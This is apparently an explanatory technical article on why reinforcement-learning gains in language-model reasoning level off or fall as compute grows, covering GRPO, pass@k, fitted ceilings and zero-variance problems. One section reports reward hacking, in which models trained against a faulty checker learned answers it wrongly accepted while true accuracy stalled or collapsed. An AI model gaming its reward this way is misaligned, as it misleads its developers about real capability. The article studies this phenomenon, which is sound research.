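# Why reasoning scores level off or fall as reinforcement-learning compute grows

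## What is trained, and what a curve of score against compute shows

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied text, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. When a computer can do the grading, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek made it prominent in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1.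 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how that work got a pretrained model to write long chains of reasoning without first showing it any worked reasoning.

Developers have since put much more computation into this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Scores usually climb as the computation grows and then level off, though in some runs they fall.

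### The training loop

RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each round of training, the software picks a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of answers to each. These answers, called rollouts, include the reasoning. A verifier, which can be a program or a model, gives each rollout a reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The next round uses the updated policy.

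In the standard setup used by Khatri and colleagues, each update uses 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 mathematics problems. A rollout can use up to 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the written solution. An automatic checker scores only the final answer, giving +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A typical run uses 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to compute the updates.

What the update needs to know is how good a rollout was compared with what the policy normally manages on that prompt. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy itself, to predict this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network and uses the other rollouts in the group as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

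Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose one of four rollouts on a problem is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by 0.433 gives the right rollout an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the quality of the estimate. If all four rollouts were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update.

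Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a single success among 16 gets 3.87, more than twice as much as the single success among four. The bias may matter little in practice, since Khatri and colleagues found similar performance when they scaled by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

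In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, even tokens in the wrong turns of a successful answer. For each token, the software divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the parameters to raise the average of these products. A limit on the ratio, usually called clipping, keeps one batch from moving the policy too far. With the limit at 0.2, if a token started at probability 0.50, training stops pushing it up at 0.60 in a right rollout and stops pushing it down at 0.40 in a wrong one.

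*DeepSeekMath* applied the procedure to a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions and 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. At a given point in a text it is

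H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over every token a in the vocabulary, where π(a) is the probability of drawing a. The usual figure for a whole policy, which both *No Free Lunch* (2025) and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) define, averages this over all positions in many sampled answers. Zero means that the policy always produces the same output.

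The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the model it started from, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

summed over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an answer that the starting model could never produce. Suppose that an answer is a single token and the starting model splits evenly between two of them. Its entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If training leaves a policy that always gives the first token, entropy has dropped to 0 and the KL divergence from the start is 0.69. *DeepSeekMath* subtracted a small multiple of this divergence (0.04 times an estimate of it) from the training objective as a leash on the policy. Khatri and colleagues leave the term out, in line with other reports of large-scale training, and so their objective contains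 no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The third quantity describes success. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n answers, n being at least k, count the c right ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

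where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n; the average over all problems is the score. With the four rollouts from before, one of them right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)² gives 0.44, and it errs on the low side on average, which is why Chen and colleagues reject it. They also drew 200 answers per problem to keep the noise down.

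The gap between the two measures can be wide. One of their code models solved 37.7% of the test problems with a single sample (pass@1) and 77.5% within a hundred (pass@100). A user benefits from the higher figure only with a way to recognise a right answer among the hundred. Both scores also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that spreads or narrows the probabilities the model samples from. For one smaller model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Coverage is pass@k with a large k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many samples.

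### The horizontal axis

RL compute is the computation spent on sampling answers and updating the model. Researchers measure it in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) or, more loosely, in training steps. Steps are easy to count, but they are hard to compare between runs because the compute per step depends on the number and length of the rollouts in a batch. In most of the smaller runs by Khatri and colleagues, the first thousand steps took around 1,500 GPU-hours. Their largest run on the same size of model had a bigger batch and used 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, about nine times as much per step.

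The compute axis is usually logarithmic, which means that equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours is the same as from 16,000 to 32,000. One reason for using this scale is that experiments on the same chart may differ a hundredfold in size. The other is that returns tend to come per multiple of compute rather than per hour. For example, a run that gains four points with every doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis its curve bends and seems to be levelling off even though it isn't approaching a limit. A curve that flattens on a logarithmic axis is therefore much stronger evidence of levelling off, because each doubling adds less than the one before. A logarithmic axis also compresses late training. On an axis from 100 to 100,000 GPU-hours, the second half of the compute takes up a tenth of the width, so a long,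 slow decline can look like a sudden drop.

### The vertical axis

"Score" can mean at least five things in this literature.

Training reward is the average score the verifier gives to the rollouts used for the updates. It requires no extra evaluation, but the policy has often seen the same problems in earlier passes through the data. A held-out validation score uses problems from the same collection that never enter training. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of them and, every 100 steps, take the average pass rate over 16 answers to each. Benchmark pass@1 comes from a separate test, such as the American mathematics competition AIME, and shows whether the improvement carries over to problems from another source. Pass@k can be computed on any of these sets. The answers can also be judged independently of the reward, to find out whether they are actually right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*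 (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the verifier reward, which training optimises, from the oracle reward, which a flawless verifier would give. The paper uses sums of decimal numbers because a flawless verifier exists for that task. For most real work, such a verifier is too expensive or does not exist, so people check a sample by hand.

A hypothetical run shows how much these can differ. The held-out set has 100 problems. At the start, the policy has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. By step 1,000, it has a 90% chance on 60 of those 80 but no longer solves the remaining 20 of them. By step 2,000, every answer to those 60 passes the verifier, but a manual check finds that a quarter of these answers are wrong.

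| Score | Start | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Held-out validation, pass@1 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Held-out validation, pass@64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Held-out answers, checked by hand | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

All five rows describe the same policy. Plotted alone, the first row suggests steady progress, but the benchmark row levels off, pass@64 falls early and stays down, and the last row starts to decline somewhere after step 1,000.

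Real runs show several of these splits. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the program meets its specification. The reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430, while the reward on training rollouts kept improving, which fits overfitting to the training problems. In small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, the held-out score kept rising after the benchmark scores had stalled. Khatri and colleagues still prefer the held-out score for forecasting because it follows a regular curve, but they leave open how well it predicts performance on other kinds of problem. Egashira and colleagues found a split between the verifier's score and the true score when they trained models against a checker that wrongly accepted near misses. By about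 step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so almost every rollout earned full reward, and the true score stuck below what a sound checker would have produced. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in ways that do not serve the task.

### Plateau, slow decline, sudden collapse

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the score stops rising, whatever the cause. In a slow decline, the score peaks and then falls over hundreds or thousands of steps. In a sudden collapse, it drops within a few evaluations, sometimes to nearly zero. Egashira and colleagues instead use "collapse" for every eventual fall in the true score, fast or slow. They define a plateau by comparison with a clean run, which has a perfect verifier. In a plateau, the score rises but settles below that of the clean run. The comparison also lets them distinguish delay, in which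 the score lags behind the clean run for a long time but ends up near the same level. Without a clean run for comparison, a delayed run stopped early is hard to tell from a plateau.

The shape of the curve alone does not identify the cause. In the same experiments, a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword produced a plateau when the keyword was "Certainly" and a collapse to near zero when it was "python". A single plateau can also have several causes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that learned to answer questions by searching, with a correct final answer as its only reward. Its score rose steadily, went flat around step 2,000 and stayed below that of Search-R1, a published agent built on a smaller model. The paper suggests that this happened partly because training had finished sharpening what the model could already do and partly because the learning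 signal had disappeared. That is plausible, but the curve does not show how much each contributed, and the two causes have different remedies.

A run's score may level off because it is nearing its ceiling, the score that this model would approach with the same data and recipe if RL compute were unlimited. Khatri and colleagues estimate this ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve. The score may also level off because of a correctable fault in the training or the measurement. The question is which causes can produce each of the three shapes, and which of those causes could be removed by more compute or a repaired recipe.

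## Curves that level off, and how a ceiling is estimated

Researchers estimate a ceiling by choosing a type of curve, fitting it to the scores a run has produced so far, and calculating where it levels off. They can't observe the ceiling directly because no run has unlimited compute. Two types of curve can fit the same scores almost perfectly but give very different ceilings, so researchers need to justify their choice of curve as much as their data.

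### The sigmoid

Khatri and colleagues use a sigmoid, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the held-out validation score after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling. Dividing 1 by the bracketed term gives the share of the total gain, A − R₀, that the run has made. When C equals Cmid, this share is 1/(1 + 1), so Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain. B sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

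Khatri and colleagues combined their best-performing settings into a recipe they call ScaleRL. For its standard form, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fit gives A = 0.610, Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. The run therefore makes half its total gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours. At four times that compute, (Cmid / C)^B is (1/4)^1.92, or 0.070, so the run has made 1/1.070, or about 93%, of its total gain. At ten times Cmid, it has made about 99%. Late in the run, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by nearly four.

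A run trained on mathematics and code together shows the separate roles of Cmid and B. It made half its gain on code by 1,675 GPU-hours and half its gain on mathematics by 2,896. But B is lower for code (1.09) than for mathematics (2.05), so the code score approaches its ceiling more slowly. On these fits, the code score needs about 113,000 GPU-hours to reach 99% of its gain, while the mathematics score needs about 27,000.

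### The 100,000-hour run

The largest test used the same 8-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours, extrapolated it, and then continued training to 100,000. The scores on the 1,000 held-out problems stayed close to the extrapolated curve, which has a ceiling of 0.645.

The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the score climbs differently there. A grid search then tries every A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of Cmid, finds the best B for each pair, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. For the large run, the estimate of A hardly depends on which stretch of training is used. It is 0.645 whether the fit starts at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, and 0.655 when the fit uses all 100,000.

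This was a real forecast, but an easier one than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values for this run (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the policy had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. The other long forecasts are similar. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, training went on to 45,000 GPU-hours, but the run had made about 90% of its gain by 16,000, where the fit stopped. These tests are good evidence that a curve that has clearly begun to level off will continue to do so as the sigmoid predicts. They don't settle the harder question of whether the first half of the climb is enough to predict the height of the ceiling.

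Khatri and colleagues also ran the standard recipe three times to measure how much the estimated ceiling, A, varies by chance. The estimates varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the team adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. All the comparisons between recipes depend on this margin, and three runs are a small sample for estimating it.

### What raises the fitted ceiling

Several changes to the setup moved A by more than that margin.

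| Run | A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768, answers up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raise the ceiling, A, by 0.035, but they also make Cmid more than four times as large. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 79% of its gain and the run with longer answers only 18%. A developer who stopped both runs there would pick the one with the lower ceiling. The larger model has little early disadvantage, since it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. When the number of rollouts per problem varied between 8 and 32, with the total batch size fixed,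 A stayed between 0.585 and 0.610 and showed no consistent trend.

The fitted ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with versions of four published recipes: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO (a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit), Mistral's Magistral, and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling. When training continued, the ScaleRL and MiniMax runs stayed close to their extrapolated curves. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so its fitted ceiling is a level the run could not hold.

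Part of the difference comes from how a recipe limits its updates. Ordinary clipping drops a token that has moved past the limit, while MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the token's weight but still uses it in the update. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO raised the fitted ceiling substantially, and within DAPO the ceiling depended on the exact clipping limit. A fix to numerical precision raised another fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

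These effects largely vanished in the finished recipe. When Khatri and colleagues returned one setting at a time to its old value and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, and the versions differed mainly in speed. For instance, going back to DAPO's loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The model and the problems were the same throughout, so the low ceilings of the weaker recipes cannot have been the limit of what that model could learn from those problems. They were closer to artefacts that a better recipe removes. Such artefacts can't be identified from the fit alone, because a faulty run can approach its own A just as smoothly as a good one.

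### Power laws and the log-linear law

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which in this setting would be

R = A − D / C^B,

where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried it on the 100,000-hour run. Fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave A = 1.0, a model that solves every problem, although the actual scores level off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. Only a fit confined to late training, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, recovered the right value.

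The error comes from the shape of the power law, which is steepest at the left of a logarithmic axis and keeps flattening from there. The sigmoid fitted to the run's scores instead steepens until about 10,900 GPU-hours and only then flattens. To pass near the early points, a power law has to flatten very gradually, which gives it a high ceiling. The problem disappears far beyond Cmid, where (Cmid / C)^B is small. Because 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x, the sigmoid there is approximately A − (A − R₀)(Cmid / C)^B, which is a power law.

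A power law can nonetheless fit RL runs very well. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They define the test loss L as one minus the pass rate and fit

log L = −k log C + E,

a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With k at 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would bring a loss of 0.50 down to 0.40. The fits explain more than 99% of the variation, for Llama 3 models as well as Qwen, and parameters fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the progress of the 72-billion one closely.

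None of this is evidence against a ceiling, because the equation sends the loss to zero as compute grows, which amounts to fixing A at 1 before looking at the data. The data also stop well short of a perfect score, since the largest Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems. Tan and colleagues link the constant rate of learning to the phase in which scores rise fast. The saturation they report is in model size, where larger models have a larger k but the advantage shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters.

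The third candidate is the log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R = R_ref + b log₁₀(C / C_ref),

where R_ref is the score at some reference compute C_ref and b is the gain per tenfold increase. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, obtain it from the sigmoid by replacing a short piece of the curve with its tangent. The slope of the sigmoid against log₁₀ C is

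b = B · ln 10 · (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀).

The curve's slope is near zero when the score is close to its starting value or its ceiling, and greatest halfway between them. A constant slope is therefore an approximation for the middle of a run. Shen and colleagues chose a constant slope because most of their runs ended before the scores flattened, which left the ceiling, A, poorly determined. They warn against reading this choice as a claim that RL gains are unbounded.

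Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both laws from a simplified model of training in which the policy first picks a solution strategy and then carries it out. For the scaling result, they assume a single training problem and a point in training after which the policy gets no better at carrying out strategies. From then on, learning changes only the probability of picking a strategy that works. If that probability goes from a to b over the fitted stretch, both the sigmoid and the log-linear law stay within an error of order (b − a)². They calculate that the error bound is below 1% for changes in that probability of up to 30%. That would explain why both laws fit so many runs. It also means that a close fit over a short stretch is not evidence for one law over the other.

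The log-linear and sigmoid laws can be told apart only at higher compute, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested them by extrapolation. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fitted curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with code levelled off, and the sigmoid fitted it better on two mathematics benchmarks, a planning benchmark and the average of all scores, while the log-linear law overpredicted by a growing margin. Scores on individual coding and planning benchmarks were too erratic for either law to forecast reliably.

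One run of each kind, on one base model, is too little evidence to conclude that mathematics training has no ceiling and mixed training does. Doubling the compute is also a weak test for a ceiling when a run is still midway through its gains, because a run with a ceiling can look log-linear over that range. With ScaleRL's B of 1.92, the score goes from 30% to 70% of its total gain as compute grows 2.4 times, and a straight line through the midpoint, plotted against log compute, is off by only about 1% of the total gain at either end.

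### Pretraining and the allocation of rollouts

If a ceiling depends on the starting model, it should be predictable before RL begins. Testing this with ordinary language models would mean repeating pretraining many times, so Shen and colleagues used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then applied GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play. For the scaling law, they did 36 RL runs across four model sizes and different amounts of pretraining.

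Their joint law is the log-linear one, with both of its constants tied to pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / C_ref).

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. Models with lower losses have higher scores at any fixed amount of RL compute. The rank correlation is 0.93 at the lowest compute level examined and 0.99 at the highest. Scores also rise more steeply with RL compute in models pretrained on more tokens, and model size adds a smaller effect.

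The law was tested by predicting each run from a fit to the other 35, with a typical error of 0.019 in the score. When all runs of the largest model size were left out of the fit, the error rose to 0.048. This second figure is the better guide to how accurately the law would predict scores for models bigger than those it was fitted to.

Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough for a sigmoid fit. Across ten of these runs, the estimated ceilings range from 0.12 to 0.47, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explains 90% of the variation. The models have the same size, architecture and RL recipe, so a difference in pretraining alone can go with a fourfold difference in the ceiling. This evidence comes from a small number of runs on a board game. The main pattern also appeared in mathematics, where Shen and colleagues used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model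 taken at between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Later checkpoints reached higher scores and improved faster under RL, but Shen and colleagues did not estimate ceilings for them.

RL compute can also be spent in different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure it as a number of rollouts,

C = B_p · n · M,

where B_p is the number of problems in a batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. A budget of one million rollouts could pay for 3,906 updates with 32 problems and 8 rollouts each, or for 61 updates with 512 rollouts each. They varied the split across three base models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours.

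With few rollouts per problem (a small n), the score rises quickly but flattens early, while a larger n makes it rise more slowly but keep improving for longer. The best n therefore grows with the compute budget, up to a limit. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 rollouts per problem did best at high compute, and raising n to 2,048 gave no further gain. The limit was lower on problems the model almost never solved. A plateau at n = 8 may therefore be caused by the small n, in which case extra compute is better used on more rollouts per problem than on more updates.

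This seems to conflict with the finding by Khatri and colleagues that the number of rollouts per problem (n) hardly matters. However, they tested n only up to 32 and used fewer problems as n rose to keep the batch size constant, whereas Cheng, Xie and colleagues, in their main experiment, fixed the number of problems and let the batch grow. Batch size alone does not explain the benefit of more rollouts, because on the easier problems, changing n changed the validation score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per batch changed it by 1.9%. The results more likely differ because of the range of n tested, since Khatri and colleagues expect clearer differences at much larger batches than they tried.

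Training set size is another limit. With 6,000 problems, scores kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, scores peaked at 256 rollouts per problem, and at 512 the policy overfitted and its validation score fell. Tan and colleagues found more tolerance for repetition. With total training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused clear overfitting. Neither result gives a general limit on reuse, but both show that more RL compute on a fixed set of problems can eventually lower the score, which none of the three curves allows for.

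### High cost is different from a ceiling

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that RL is an inefficient way to turn compute into capability, even where scores are still rising. From published charts such as OpenAI's for o1, he estimated that it takes ten times the RL compute to match the benefit of letting a model use about three times as much compute when it answers. Matching a hundredfold increase in answering compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute. He also estimated that RL compute must grow as the cube of pretraining compute to give the same benefit, so a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would correspond to a millionfold increase in RL compute. Developers began with very little RL compute, so their first increases added little to the total used for training. Once RL makes up a large part of that total, another tenfold increase adds far more.

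Ord linked this to how little information RL extracts. In pretraining a model learns something from every token, while in RL a rollout of thousands of tokens may yield only a single right-or-wrong verdict. A critic pointed out, and Ord accepted, that a constant disadvantage cannot explain the shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same progress, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift right but keep its shape. The slope is shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as training proceeds.

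Growing answer length would have that effect. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. With that kind of growth, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length. The critic's own estimate was that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute (an exponent of 1.5 to 2), rather than a million times as much. He also expected better results once developers spend more on new training problems, because so far it has been cheaper for them to add compute than data.

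Another objection was that letting a model think for longer has its own plateau, which RL training raises, so the older model would not catch up however long it ran. Ord agreed that RL lets models make productive use of much longer reasoning, and he attributes most of its benefit to this. He concluded that developers pay for the training and then again for every long answer. His critics replied that customers will pay more for harder tasks, which is an economic question that the shape of a training curve cannot settle.

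Even if Ord's figures are right, they describe slow logarithmic progress, which has no ceiling. Suppose the curve fitted to the 100,000-GPU-hour ScaleRL run rises 30 points from its start to its ceiling. On that sigmoid, the doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 1.4 points, the next adds 0.5 and the one after that 0.15. If progress were instead log-linear at 1.4 points per doubling, ten more doublings would add 14 points, though they would take about a thousand times the compute, which might be too expensive. Under the sigmoid, the same thousandfold increase adds less than one point, and further gains require a different model, dataset or recipe. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note that Meta has reported log-linear gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark. Those gains could still level off with more compute, because the middle of a sigmoid also looks straight.

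### Limits of the fitted ceiling

With A above R₀ and B above zero, the sigmoid rises at every value of C, so it cannot describe a decline. If a run peaks and then falls, the best-fitting sigmoid flattens into a line through the late scores, below the peak, and the fall appears only as a pattern in the errors. The method of Cheng, Xie and colleagues makes declines even harder to see, because it keeps only the points at which the validation score sets a new record. That is reasonable for finding the best score available for a given budget. But the resulting frontier could never have turned down, even though their runs on small problem sets did, so a researcher has to look at the raw scores to find a decline.

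A fitted A also applies only to one model, dataset and recipe. The ScaleRL values range from 0.585 to 0.710 across changes in batch size, answer length, training data and model, and the chess ceilings vary much more with pretraining alone. An A of 0.61 means that the policy would succeed in 61% of attempts on problems drawn from this training collection, and easier or harder problems would change that number. Comparing ceilings from two laboratories that used different validation sets therefore means little.

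Even within a single run, a ceiling estimated from validation scores can be a poor guide to results on other tests. In the small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues that stalled on benchmarks, a fit to the validation scores would still have forecast further gains. The larger batch did not stall, and it scored much higher on benchmarks at every stage despite its slow start on the validation problems. Khatri and colleagues do not establish why, but they found that entropy followed nearly the same path, step for step, in the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. A faster loss of variety in the smaller-batch run is therefore an unlikely explanation.

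## Problems that stop teaching because every sampled answer gets the same reward

When all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, the group contributes nothing to the reward part of a GRPO update, because every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so the software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The run uses compute to generate a whole group of long answers but gets no reward signal for changing the policy. Researchers call these zero-variance problems, but whether a problem has zero variance also depends on the policy, so the same problem may give mixed results a hundred steps later.

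### The chance that a group gives a signal

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a group has G independent rollouts. They all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group contains both right and wrong answers, so the chance of a usable signal is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of solving the problem, p | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
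|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.40 |

Larger groups help less than the table suggests, because each one uses more rollouts. At p = 0.001, a run needs on average 63 groups of 16, or about 1,000 rollouts, to get one mixed group. With groups of 512, it needs 2.5 groups, or about 1,280 rollouts. Larger groups do reduce the number of updates that pass before a mixed group appears. The hard set that Cheng, Xie and colleagues used had 5,000 problems. With 32 of them in a batch, visiting each problem 63 times takes nearly 10,000 updates, while 2.5 visits take about 390. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that larger groups improved coverage on these problems by finding rare successes, and also reduced interference between problems.

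How useful a mixed group is depends on p, the probability of a correct answer. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports gains that roughly follow this pattern. Problems that the policy had solved one to six times in eight improved by 0.16 to 0.18 by the next visit, while those at the two ends of the range improved by only 0.05 and 0.02. Some of the gain at the low end may be chance, since the policy will tend to do better next time on a problem it failed eight times through bad luck.

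### From missing signal to plateau

A policy might start with p = 0.5 on 70% of its training problems and p = 0.001 on the rest. Its score is 0.35, and in a batch of 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, about 34 groups are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. Training raises the easier problems to p = 0.99, which brings the score to 0.69 but leaves only about five mixed groups per batch. By the time the easier problems reach p = 0.999, the average batch has less than one mixed group and the score has leveled off at 0.70. The model may well be able to learn the remaining 30%, but its answers to those problems are almost always all wrong, so they rarely provide a training signal.

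Something close to this happened in a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), where plain GRPO readily learned the easy problems and made no progress on the hard ones. Evidence from training runs is less direct. Across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems in each batch on which every rollout failed. But a policy that improves for any reason will fail fewer problems, so the correlation can't show how much the lack of signal on those problems hurt the weaker runs.

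### Waiting for the first success

Problems that the policy almost never solves limit the final score more than those it has mastered, which have little left to add. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows the difficulty in a toy task where an agent must press coloured buttons in the right order. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the starting policy succeeded in 60% of samples, and GRPO raised that to 100% within eight updates. With red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no success and the rate stayed at zero. An agent that recorded its failures could have ruled out combinations one by one. GRPO keeps no such record, and when every attempt fails, it doesn't make the failed combinations less likely, so the next group may repeat them.

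Once the model first solves a hard problem, it can improve on it quickly, because GRPO gives extra weight to a lone success in a group of samples. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many steps and then are suddenly solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports similar jumps on coding problems after hundreds or thousands of steps per problem. In a large mixed collection, no single problem gets that many training steps, so the jump is less likely.

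Luck therefore plays a large part in what a run learns. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.001, about 36% of runs would still have seen no success after 63 groups of 16. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in very small models, with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, and a skill that appeared at varying rates in their pretraining text. When the skill was rare, a run learned it either everywhere or not at all. Across 910 further runs and twelve changes to the training recipe, the number of successful groups was a better predictor of whether a run would learn the skill than the number of problems or attempts. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. If the same holds for large models, two runs with equal RL compute can settle at different levels because one happened to find the first few successes.

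### The Matthew effect

Problems that the policy can already solve produce most of the groups with mixed rewards, so they get most of the improvement. Noukhovitch, Ivison, Lambert and Courville (2026) call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs by Never Giving Up*, they propose a method called Never Give Up for the problems that improve little.

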